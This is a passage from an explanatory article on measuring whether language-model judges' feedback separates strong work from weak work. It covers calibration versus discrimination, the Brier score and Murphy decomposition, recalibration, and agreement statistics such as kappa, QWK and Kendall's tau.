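# Measuring whether language model feedback separates strong work from weak work

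## What does it mean for feedback to tell strong work from weak work?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, will assess almost any work pasted into them. Students ask for comments on essays, programmers on code, and researchers on grant proposals, and the model replies with a few paragraphs and, if asked, a mark. This feedback separates strong work from weak work if better pieces get better assessments than worse ones. Nobody can tell whether it does from a single reply, because this is a property of many assessments taken together.

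Suppose a teacher submits three essays on the causes of the First World War to a language model for feedback. One argues a clear thesis and deals with the evidence against it. Another lists the usual causes competently but argues nothing. The third gets the alliances wrong and contradicts itself. Each comes back described as "a solid draft with room to improve", with some praise for the structure, a suggestion to deepen the analysis, and a score of 7 or 8 out of 10. Each student would probably find the reply reasonable, but a teacher comparing the three replies couldn't tell which essay each was about.

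### How a model acts as a judge

Researchers use the term "judge" for whoever or whatever assesses the work, which here is usually a language model and sometimes a human rater. Setting up a model as a judge takes little more than a paragraph of instructions, called the prompt, with the work pasted underneath. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample prompt in which the model is an expert evaluator that must write out its reasoning, then give a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The prompt doesn't explain how a 6 differs from an 8. The guide also has a version in which the model picks the better of two answers, and it describes another that includes a reference answer, for factual questions where the model may not know the truth itself.

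Many prompts also include a rubric, a written description of what the judge should look for. The prompt in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) tells the model that it is a fair judge and asks for detailed feedback based strictly on the rubric, followed by a whole-number score from 0 to 4. The educational researcher Sadler (1989) writes in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems* that human assessors also reach a judgment before putting a number on it. Some grading systems ask for separate scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology as well as a comment. Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026) warn in *Beyond Score Accuracy* that output of this kind can "create an appearance of thorough analytic evaluation".

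Sadler describes grading as comparing a piece of work either with a standard or with other pieces. A teacher with thirty essays can do both. A model scoring one essay at a time usually sees only that essay, so it has no others to compare it with, and if it is given only a scale from 1 to 10, any standard it applies has to come from its training.

### Six essays and four judges

Checking a judge requires an independent standard of quality for the same works, called the criterion. In the made-up table below, the criterion is an expert panel's agreed mark out of 10, and four judges have scored the same six essays.

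| Essay | Criterion | Flat judge | Severe judge | Noisy judge | Good judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| D | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| E | 8 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| F | 9 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Discrimination is how far a judge's assessments differ, in the right direction, between better and worse work. The term does not imply unfairness here; medical statisticians use it for models that predict patient outcomes. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* explains it by drawing two patients at random. If the model discriminates perfectly, the patient with the higher predicted outcome also has the higher actual outcome. The same check works for essays, and six essays make fifteen pairs. The severe judge puts all fifteen in the right order. The good judge orders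 fourteen correctly and ties A with B. The noisy judge gets ten right and five wrong, and the flat judge, who gives every essay the class average, orders none.

Calibration is a different property. A judge is calibrated if the works it gives a particular score average that quality. The flat judge is perfectly calibrated, since the six essays it gave a 6 average exactly 6. The severe judge is not, because an essay it gives a 5 is worth 7. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a step-by-step guide for medical researchers, calls for both properties because a model can have either one without the other. Forecasting researchers have an exact method for separating the two, but the table is enough to show the difference.

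The example also shows that average error can mislead. The flat judge and the severe judge both miss the panel's mark by two points on average, although the severe judge sorts the essays perfectly and the flat judge doesn't sort them at all. The noisy judge misses by slightly more than two points, so it looks worse than the flat judge even though its scores carry some information about the essays' quality.

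The severe judge's fault is called severity, which *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) defines as a systematic tendency to score low relative to a reference; leniency is the opposite. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) reports that specialists in human rating generally consider this the most pervasive and damaging rater error. That seems right for an exam with a pass mark. For telling works apart, though, constant severity is the least troubling fault in the table, because anyone who knows about it can add two points to every score. The flat judge's fault is worse because no arithmetic on its scores can put the essays in order.

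Severity also makes no sense without a criterion, although people often measure it without one. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) found in *Rating the Ratings* that researchers called raters lenient whenever the average rating was above the middle of the scale. This assumes that the work deserves a middle rating on average, so a fair judge grading a class of very good essays would look lenient.

What the flat judge does is an extreme case of compression, the use of a narrower range of scores than the range of quality in the work. The observation is old. Saal and colleagues trace it to a paper from 1922, whose author, Kingsbury, called it "fear of making distinctions". Scores can bunch anywhere on the scale. Raters who stay near the midpoint show what psychologists call central tendency, while the three history essays at 7 or 8 bunch higher up. (The older literature says "restriction of range"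 for compression in general. Statisticians also use that name for a problem with the sample of works, so it is better avoided here.)

Compressed scores can still separate strong work from weak work. A judge who gave the six essays 5.5, 5.7, 5.9, 6.1, 6.3 and 6.5 would use a tenth of the scale and still rank them perfectly. But most prompts ask for whole numbers, and a narrow range of whole numbers forces ties.

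Papers on model judges don't always distinguish these terms. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) describe ratings that cluster near the top of the scale as "poorly calibrated". By the definitions above, such ratings are compressed and somewhat lenient.

### What makes feedback sound calibrated

In ordinary speech, "calibrated" describes the manner of a reply that seems measured and fair. A reply gives this impression when it hedges (the argument is "largely" convincing, a section "could be" stronger), roughly balances praise and criticism, and puts any score at or a little above the middle of the scale.

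A reviewer can write hedges, criticisms and scores without reading the work. For example, this comment fits both the essay with the clear thesis and the one with the wrong alliances: "A thoughtful piece with a clear central idea. Some claims would benefit from more support, and the transitions are occasionally abrupt. 7/10." Almost every essay has some claim that could use more support. A hedge, a criticism or a 7 is informative to the author only if other works would not have received it.

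*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of model feedback on statistics exams, reports a case in which a student did not answer a question correctly. The model opened with "Good work" and then reminded the student that an answer is complete only when it covers every part of the question, which is true of any exam answer.

Some parts of a comment are harder than others to write without reading the work. Zhao and colleagues sort the contents of feedback into praise, missing content, misconceptions and suggestions for improvement. A judge can attach stock praise and stock suggestions to any essay. But to point out that a student has confused two ideas, the judge has to find where that happened, and the remark will usually be false of a different essay. So the presence of all four kinds of remark is by itself weak evidence that the judge can tell strong work from weak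 work. One would have to check whether the remarks change when the work does.

Middling scores are also attractive because they are never very wrong. The flat judge in the table is at most three points off, while the noisy judge is three points off on three of the six essays. An assessor who mostly wants to avoid embarrassing errors therefore has a reason to give every essay a 6.

A moderate tone isn't evidence that a judge can or can't tell strong work from weak work. Many drafts are solid with room to improve, and a judge who discriminates well will say so. Calibration in the statistical sense is a property of a set of scores checked against a set of works, so a single reply can't be called calibrated or uncalibrated.

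### Choosing, passing and revising

How much a judge's faults matter depends on what the reader wants to do with the assessment.

Someone choosing the best of several drafts only needs the judge to rank the best one first. Severity does no harm here, since the severe judge picks F, as the panel would. The noisy judge picks E, which is one point worse and may be tolerable. Ties are more harmful. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, works through a case with four candidate answers whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the user has to pick at random, and the expected quality of the choice drops from 0.90 to about 0.74. The judge is then useless for this choice, even though it may do well on average across many sets of answers.

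Whether a single work passes or fails depends on the level of its score, not just its rank. With a pass mark of 6, the panel and the good judge would both pass D, E and F. The severe judge ranks the essays perfectly but fails D, which deserved a 7. The noisy judge also fails D and passes A, the worst of the six. The flat judge passes every essay, and would fail every essay if the mark were 7. This is why *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a paper on marking students' mathematics, separates comparing two answers from scoring one, since grading against a rubric requires what it terms calibrated absolute judgments. Mistakes far from the pass mark, such as confusing a 3 with a 4 when the mark is 6, don't change the result.

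Even an accurate score does little to help an author revise. In Sadler's account, a learner needs to know what good work looks like, compare the present draft with it, and act to narrow the gap. A bare grade is "too deeply coded" to help with that. Comments can help if they are specific to the draft. Writing them requires a kind of discrimination that ranking doesn't test. Two essays might both deserve a 5, one because its reasoning is muddled and the other because it lacks evidence. They should get the same mark but quite different comments. If the judge also scores reasoning, evidence and style separately, it should be able to give each a different score. Sunkavalli notes that compression distorts this profile of strengths and weaknesses, and so does halo, where one overall impression influences every sub-score.

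A reviser also needs to know whether the new draft is better than the old one. This is hard to judge because the two drafts share a topic, an author and most of their sentences, and the difference in quality may be small. A judge that reliably separates excellent essays from very poor ones could still be unable to tell which draft is better.

One assessment often serves several of these purposes, as staff appraisals have long done. *Multiple uses of performance appraisal prevalence and correlates* reports a survey of industrial psychologists about appraisals used both to compare employees with one another and to identify differences within a single employee, and it treats these uses as possibly conflicting. Passing a test for one use doesn't show that a judge is fit for another.

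### Quality has no single true value

The discussion so far has relied on the criterion column, but a real essay doesn't come with one. Anyone can check an essay's length or spelling, but quality mostly can't be looked up in this way. Sadler observes that there is often no independent way to confirm a judgment about a student's work at the time, and that "the final court of appeal is to another qualitative judgment". On Sadler's view, a second marker doesn't solve this, because the second marker would also be making a qualitative judgment. Saal and colleagues make a similar point about definitions of severity that refer to a true score, which no psychologist can observe.

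The problem is worse for some kinds of work than for others. Sadler contrasts sharp criteria, such as whether a sum is correct, with fuzzy ones, such as originality, where a piece can fall anywhere between wholly derivative and wholly new. Whether a function returns the right output is a fairly sharp criterion, unlike whether a research proposal is worth funding.

Sometimes more than one rating is right. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that people can reasonably disagree about whether a long answer is more helpful than a short one. If raters must choose one option, the record shows a single rating where a careful rater might have accepted two. A model that chooses the other option then looks wrong when it has only interpreted the question differently.

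A flawed criterion can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. SIOP, the professional society for industrial psychologists, lists deficiency and contamination among the faults a criterion can have in *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024). A deficient criterion leaves out something relevant, and a contaminated one includes something irrelevant. A panel that marks essays on grammar alone has a deficient criterion. If a panel is unconsciously impressed by length, its criterion is contaminated, and a model with the same bias will agree with the panel. More generally, Eckes notes that raters can agree closely with each other and still be inaccurate.

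Any test of whether feedback separates strong work from weak work needs a criterion for which work is stronger, such as an expert panel's judgment, a set of hidden tests for code or a later outcome. The result is only as good as that criterion. Reasonable readers disagree mostly about close cases, and few competent historians would prefer an essay that gets the alliances wrong to one with a clear thesis. For close cases, a model can be compared with the human ceiling, which is how well a second qualified person does against the same criterion. If experienced teachers can't agree on which of two essays is better, a model that picks the "wrong" one hasn't shown much of a defect.

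## Can a judge be well calibrated and still tell us nothing?

A judge can be well calibrated and still tell us almost nothing. The flat judge in the six-essay table gave every essay the class average and was perfectly calibrated. Weather forecasters met the same problem long ago. Anyone who knows that it rains on 30% of days can forecast a 30% chance of rain every morning and be well calibrated. Meteorologists developed a method to distinguish this forecaster from one who knows something about tomorrow's weather, and it works for essays too.

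### The Brier score

Suppose an expert panel will pass or fail each essay, and the judge states the probability that it passes. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring such statements by squaring the gap between each probability and the result, then averaging:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

N is the number of essays, pᵢ is the probability stated for essay i, and yᵢ is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better, so a judge who gives an essay a 70% chance of passing scores 0.3², or 0.09, if it passes and 0.7², or 0.49, if it fails.

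Squaring the error rewards a judge for reporting its true estimate. If an essay has probability q of passing and the judge reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. Prati and Johari (2026) show in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that absolute error doesn't have this property. A judge that estimates a 70% chance of passing has an expected absolute error of 0.42 if it reports 70%, but only 0.30 if it reports 100%.

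A judge can get a low Brier score without assessing individual essays. If 95% of a class passes, a judge that gives every essay a 95% chance of passing scores 0.0475 without reading any of them.

### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the Brier score into three parts. The derivation takes only a little algebra.

We group the essays by the probability the judge stated. Group k has nₖ essays, the judge gave them all pₖ, and a fraction fₖ of them passed. The base rate b is the fraction of essays in the whole class that passed.

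In group k, each essay that passed contributes (1 − pₖ)² and each one that failed contributes pₖ². The group's average score is therefore

fₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − fₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ)

The first term on the right is the squared difference between the probability the judge assigned to the group and the fraction of the group that passed, fₖ. The second term would remain even if the judge had assigned exactly fₖ, because the group contains both passes and fails.

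The next step is to average that second term over all the groups, weighting each by its size. The weighted average of fₖ is b, so the weighted average of fₖ² is b² plus the weighted average of (fₖ − b)². Subtracting one from the other gives

Σ (nₖ/N) fₖ(1 − fₖ) = b(1 − b) − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)²

Putting the pieces together:

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

The three terms are miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty. Miscalibration is zero when the pass rate in every group matches the stated probability. Resolution measures how far the groups' pass rates differ from the base rate, and it enters with a minus sign because it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the class, and is largest when half of it passes. (Meteorologists often call the first term "reliability", although a high value is bad.)

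### One hundred essays

Suppose 50 out of 100 essays pass. Judge A assigns every essay a 50% chance of passing. Judge B assigns 90% to 50 essays, of which 40 pass, and 30% to the other 50, of which 10 pass. In the last two columns of the table, B's percentages change but its groups stay the same.

| | Judge A | Judge B | B relabelled | B swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 50% for all | 90% and 30% | 80% and 20% | 30% and 90% |
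| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Judge A has one group, whose pass rate is the base rate, so its miscalibration and resolution are both zero. Judge B's groups have pass rates of 80% and 20%. B's predictions are ten points off in each group, which gives a miscalibration of 0.1², or 0.01. The pass rates are 30 points above and below the base rate, which gives a resolution of 0.3², or 0.09. B's score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17.

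Someone who looked at calibration alone would prefer A, but only B can help a teacher decide which essays to look at first. A teacher who didn't know the pass rate would still learn from A that about half the class will need a resit, but not which half.

If we relabel B's two answers as 80% and 20%, the miscalibration disappears and the score falls to 0.16. The AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen passing essay gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen failing one, stays at 0.80 because relabelling doesn't change how B ranks the essays. Ten of the essays in the upper group still fail, and we would have to look at the essays again to find out which ten, because B gave the whole group the same probability.

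*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) proves that, in general, a forecast that contains less information than another cannot have higher resolution. Relabelled answers are computed from the old ones, so they can't contain more information, but they can contain less. For example, relabelling both of B's answers as 50% would turn B into A.

*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) describes an easier way to remember the three terms. It uses three scores for the judge: one for its original answers, one after perfect relabelling, and one with the base rate in place of every answer. For B these scores are 0.17, 0.16 and 0.25. Miscalibration is the first minus the second, resolution is the third minus the second, and uncertainty is the third.

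### Direction and grouping

Resolution ignores whether the higher predictions go to the stronger essays. The swapped version of B gives 30% to the group where most essays pass and 90% to the group where most fail. Its resolution is still 0.09, because the formula depends only on how the pass rates of the groups differ. Prati and Johari give the extreme case of a classifier that always states the exact opposite of the truth. It has the highest possible resolution and a miscalibration of 1.

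A perfectly inverted judge is informative in a sense, because anyone who knew it was inverted could reverse its answers and have a perfect judge. But a student who takes its feedback at face value would be better off with none. In an example from Pohle, a forecaster who reverses the sign of good information has a mean squared error of 5, compared with 2 for one who has no information and 1 for one who uses it properly. A test of a judge therefore has to check the sign as well as the resolution, for instance by confirming that the AUC is above 0.5.

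A different problem is that small groups inflate resolution. If a judge gives every essay a different probability, such as 71%, 72% and 73.5%, each group contains one essay and its pass rate is either 0 or 1. Resolution then equals uncertainty, its maximum, however good or bad the judge is. The effect is weaker when groups contain several essays, but it doesn't disappear. A judge who assigned ten different values at random to the 100 essays above would show a resolution of about 0.023 on average, by chance.

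The usual remedy is to merge nearby values into bins, but the result then depends on the choice of bins. Prati and Johari also describe a version without bins, which uses isotonic regression. This finds the best-fitting relabelling of the judge's probabilities in which a higher stated probability never gets a lower new one. Because the relabelling can't reverse the judge's order, the best one for the swapped B is 50% for everything, so the resolution is zero. The drawback is that a judge whose errors go up and down along the scale gets less credit than it might deserve.

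### Graded scores

Most essays get marks rather than a pass or fail, and the split works for marks as well. Relabelling now means replacing each score with the average criterion mark of the works that received it. The mean squared error of the judge's scores is then

miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

where miscalibration is the average squared gap between the judge's scores and the relabelled ones, resolution is the variance of the relabelled scores, and uncertainty is the variance of the criterion itself.

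The uncertainty for the six essays in the earlier table is 4.67. Most of the judges in that table gave each score only once, so the figures below use isotonic regression for the relabelling.

| Judge | Mean squared error | Miscalibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 4.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Severe | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.67 |
| Noisy | 6.00 | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| Good | 0.33 | 0.25 | 4.58 |

The severe judge's error is entirely miscalibration, while the flat judge's error comes entirely from its lack of resolution. Relabelling would reduce the noisy judge's error to 2.67, well below the flat judge's. Six essays are far too few for a real test, and some of the noisy judge's resolution is probably luck.

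Squared error is one of a family of losses for which the split holds. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, treat all losses of the form

L(y, x) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

where y is the true mark, x is the judge's score and φ is any convex function. Choosing φ(t) = t² gives squared error. These are, under mild conditions, exactly the losses that an honest estimate of the average minimises. Delong and Wüthrich show that resolution is then the loss between the relabelled scores and the overall average, and miscalibration is the loss between the relabelled scores and the judge's own.

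Average absolute error is outside this family because it is minimised by the median, not the mean. Pohle extends the split to medians and other targets, if the loss suits the target. Arnold and colleagues cover judges who give a whole distribution, such as a 20% chance of a 6, 50% of a 7 and 30% of an 8.

### Does calibration matter more for pass marks?

A reasonable objection is that many decisions depend on the level of a score. Suppose a teacher will pass an essay unread if it has at least an 85% chance of deserving to pass. Judge B scores 50 essays above that threshold. The teacher expects about five of them to be bad, but ten are. B ranks the essays as well as before, but because it is miscalibrated, the teacher passes twice as many bad essays as expected.

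This is true, but calibration alone doesn't help much with such decisions. Judge A never gives an essay more than 50%, so the teacher has to read all 100. After relabelling, B's top group is at 80%, and the teacher still has to read all 100. If the teacher's cutoff were 75%, the relabelled B would save reading 50 essays, with the number of mistakes expected at 80%, while A would still save none.

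The stronger reply is that someone with labelled examples can repair calibration afterwards, which is called recalibration. It works like the relabelling in the 100-essay example, but the new labels are worked out in advance. The person collects works of known quality, finds how often works with each stated probability passed, and uses those rates for new works. Essay graders can use a small set of anchor essays in a similar way. Besides isotonic regression, a common technique is temperature scaling, which uses a single number to move all the probabilities towards the middle or away from it.

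In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four language models multiple-choice factual questions and computed each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. They then applied temperature scaling, using a separate set of 1,000 questions to choose the scaling that minimised expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. They note that this improves calibration but keeps the confidence values in the same order, so the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones doesn't change. The models also rated their own confidence in one of ten classes, from "no chance" to "almost certain", and these ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the computed confidence did.

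Recalibration has limits that make the reply weaker than it first looks. It needs labelled works, and a student with one essay has none. The correction is also specific to the class that supplied the labels. Suppose relabelled B meets a new class in which 80% of essays pass, and it still puts 80% of the good essays and 20% of the bad ones in its upper group. Now 94% of the upper group and 50% of the lower group pass, so B's labels of 80% and 20% are wrong again, although its AUC is still 0.80. Pohle adds that a forecaster's systematic mistakes are hard to know exactly and may change over time.

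A correction that works on average can also fail for particular kinds of work. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports that temperature scaling repaired the overall calibration of a set of decision models. In Portuguese, one of them had a calibration error of 0.045 overall but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. Measured calibration error tends to be too high in small groups, which explains part of the difference but probably not most of it. A teacher who recalibrates a judge on history essays should check it again before using it on lab reports.

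### Language models' stated confidence

Several studies from 2026 measure calibration and discrimination separately for language models. Most concern a model's confidence in its own answers, a different task from judging someone else's essay. Those answers are either right or wrong, which gives the studies a clear criterion.

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared three sources of confidence on 842 factual and mathematical questions: the model's stated confidence, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity), and agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question.

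| Source of confidence | Expected calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The methods rank in opposite order on calibration and resolution. Stated confidence looks best calibrated because it stays close to the base rate of 28% correct, much like judge A. Agreement among samples is the worst calibrated, but it has twice the resolution and the best Brier score. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to stronger ones.

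The same study shows how much stated confidence depends on the wording of the request. The researchers asked for confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a decision to answer or pass when the penalty for a wrong answer was twice the reward for a right one. The strongest correlation between any two of these measures was 0.25. The model gave a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies to the first request, but in over a quarter of those cases it chose to pass when given the third. A correction fitted to one prompt may therefore be wrong for the next, which is another limit on recalibration.

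A reliability diagram, the commonly used plot of stated confidence against actual accuracy, can also hide the difference. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares a small image-reading model's stated confidence with its internal confidence on clean images, where the model was right 99% of the time. Both signals sat near the diagonal, and the two diagrams looked the same. But the AUC for detecting errors was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for internal confidence. A judge that is always confident will be well calibrated when nearly every answer is right.

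The reverse can also happen. For *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rate themselves on 38 tasks. Stated confidence had reasonable resolution but high calibration error, because the models were too optimistic. Judge B has the same kind of fault, and recalibration should help. The models also rated how pleasant each task was. These ratings predicted mistakes poorly, and their calibration error was low only because they stayed close to the mean. Reported effort was the best signal for both calibration and resolution, with more effort predicting failure.

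Training a model to be calibrated can produce the same pattern as judge A. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward that subtracted the squared gap between its stated confidence and the result. The squared gap is the Brier score for a single answer, so the reward should favor resolution as well as calibration. Calibration error fell during training, but the AUC didn't rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

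Wang and colleagues trace this to the confidence values the model gave before training. The models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, even when many answers were wrong. A model can only learn from the values it tries, so it moved between a few high values until its average confidence matched its accuracy. When the researchers first trained the model on examples spread evenly over the whole range of confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. This is consistent with Pohle's result, which concerns relabelling finished answers, because retraining can lead the model to use information that its earlier answers left out.

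Forecasts of real events show why the base rate belongs in any such comparison. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events, and did not let the models look anything up. On events after the models' training data ended, four Claude models from 2025 had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Those scores are better than the 0.25 of a coin-toss forecast, but only 0.024 to 0.033 better than the score of about 0.216 from a constant forecast at the base rate. A small Qwen model did worse than the constant forecast.

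In *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, some other language models had both low miscalibration and substantial resolution, close to or better than the prediction market's. The benchmark's random baseline had almost no resolution and very large miscalibration. It is a worse forecaster than judge A, who also can't tell which essays will pass but correctly predicts how many will.

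## Which statistics show discrimination, and which hide it?

Murphy's decomposition separates how informative a judge's scores are from how well calibrated they are. Studies of model judges are more likely to report the model's rate of agreement or correlation with human marks. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) surveyed 24 recent papers and found that the choice of statistic mostly followed the type of scale, and that the papers rarely explained how they handled ties or missing verdicts. These choices matter because the same judge can score very well on one statistic and very badly on another.

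Suppose an expert panel scores 100 essays on a scale from 1 to 6, giving 15 essays a 3, 70 a 4 and 15 a 5. One judge gives every essay a 4. Another scores every essay one point lower than the panel does, so its ranking matches the panel's exactly.

| Statistic | Always 4 | One point low |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 70% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | −0.27 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0 | 0.38 |
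| Pearson correlation | undefined | 1 |
| Kendall's tau-b | undefined | 1 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 |

### Agreement and kappa

Exact agreement is the share of works to which the judge and the panel give the same mark. A judge can raise it by favoring the most common mark. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021), a paper on essay scoring, points out that giving every essay the most frequent score can produce an accuracy of 60% or more.

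Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge assigned the same set of marks at random. For a judge who always gives a 4, both are 70%, so kappa is 0. The judge who scores one point low never matches the panel, so its kappa is below zero even though its ranking is perfect. Kappa therefore exposes a judge who gives every piece of work the same mark, but it doesn't distinguish severity from poor judgment.

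Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers that human experts have compared. The judges agreed with the experts on 79% to 85% of pairs, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance explains only part of the gap, since 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. Ties may also contribute, because the agreement figure excluded pairs that the experts called ties, while kappa apparently included them.

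Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. Take a judge that passes 90% of good essays and fails 90% of bad ones. If half the essays are good, its kappa is 0.80, but if only 5% are good, the same judge has a kappa of 0.43. For pass-or-fail verdicts, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend Youden's J, which avoids this problem:

J = share of good works passed − share of bad works passed

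The judge's J is 0.80 in both classes. J is also the fraction of the true difference between classes that appears in the judge's pass rates. If 60% of one class's essays are good and 40% of another's, a judge with a J of 0.80 will report pass rates that differ by 16 points instead of 20.

Collot and colleagues describe two judges that looked for rule violations in 1,000 model answers, 8.3% of which broke a rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the other answers. The other caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge has higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, because most answers broke no rule, but the first has a higher J, 0.61 to 0.49. Someone for whom false alarms are a serious problem might still reasonably choose the second.

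Reporting more statistics doesn't always add evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch show that Pearson's r, Spearman's rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all equal when there are only two possible verdicts. Neither these statistics nor kappa shows whether a judge errs by passing too much or too little. In Zhu's *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists and got about 95% of the verdicts right. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so almost all its errors were lenient.

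Researchers who study essay scoring mostly use quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, which treats a large error as worse than a near miss. *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025) defines it as

QWK = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that got an i from one assessor and a j from the other, Eᵢⱼ is the number we would expect by chance, and N is the number of marks on the scale. Because the weights are squared differences, a little algebra turns this into

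QWK = 2 × covariance / (panel variance + judge variance + squared difference in averages)

The covariance measures how far the judge's scores rise and fall with the panel's. Severity lowers QWK by increasing the denominator, and compression lowers it too, so a middling QWK has several possible causes. The judge who scores one point low gets 0.38, and so would a judge with the right average and spread whose correlation with the panel was only 0.38. Adding a point to every score would fix only the first judge's scores.

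Albatarni and Elsayed, in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, show that QWK can also be unstable or misleading depending on the number of essays, the balance of marks and the range of the scale. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) adds that QWK's squared penalty doesn't necessarily match how serious an error is under the rubric. Reporting severity separately is one partial remedy. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) does this with the standardized mean difference, the gap between the two averages in units of standard deviation.

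### Correlation and ranking

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Adding two points to every score or proportionally halving the range of the scores leaves the correlation (r) unchanged. This is useful for measuring discrimination, but a judge with a correlation of 1 could still fail every essay. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore requires a judge first to correlate well enough with the human consensus, and then to have an average kappa within one standard deviation of the human average.

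Kendall's tau uses only the order of the works. It is the share of all pairs ordered correctly minus the share ordered wrongly. If there are no ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, as *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows. The noisy judge from the six-essay table got ten pairs right and five wrong, so its tau is 0.33.

Ties complicate this, and model judges produce a lot of them. Imagine a judge who gives the best of those six essays a 7 and the other five a 6. It orders five pairs correctly and ties the other ten. If we divide by all 15 pairs, tau is 0.33, the same as for the noisy judge. If we leave out the ties, it is a perfect 1. The common compromise is tau-b:

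τ_b = (C − D) / √((n − t₁)(n − t₂))

C and D are the numbers of pairs in the right and wrong order, n is the total number of pairs, and t₁ and t₂ are the numbers of pairs tied by the panel and by the judge. The formula gives 0.58. All three figures are correct, but if a paper reports only "Kendall's tau", readers can't tell which version it used.

Tied scores can improve a reported result. *Ties Matter* (2023), a study of automatic metrics for scoring text, found that sorting one metric's scores into wide bins could greatly increase its average correlation within groups of outputs. Correlation is undefined when every score in a group is the same, so some groups dropped out of the average. The usual versions of tau also give no credit for a correct tie. In the paper's example, one metric misranks 1 of 15 pairs when ties count and another misranks 6, yet existing versions of tau score the first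 the same as the second or lower.

The AUC counts ties as half:

AUC = P(strong work scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

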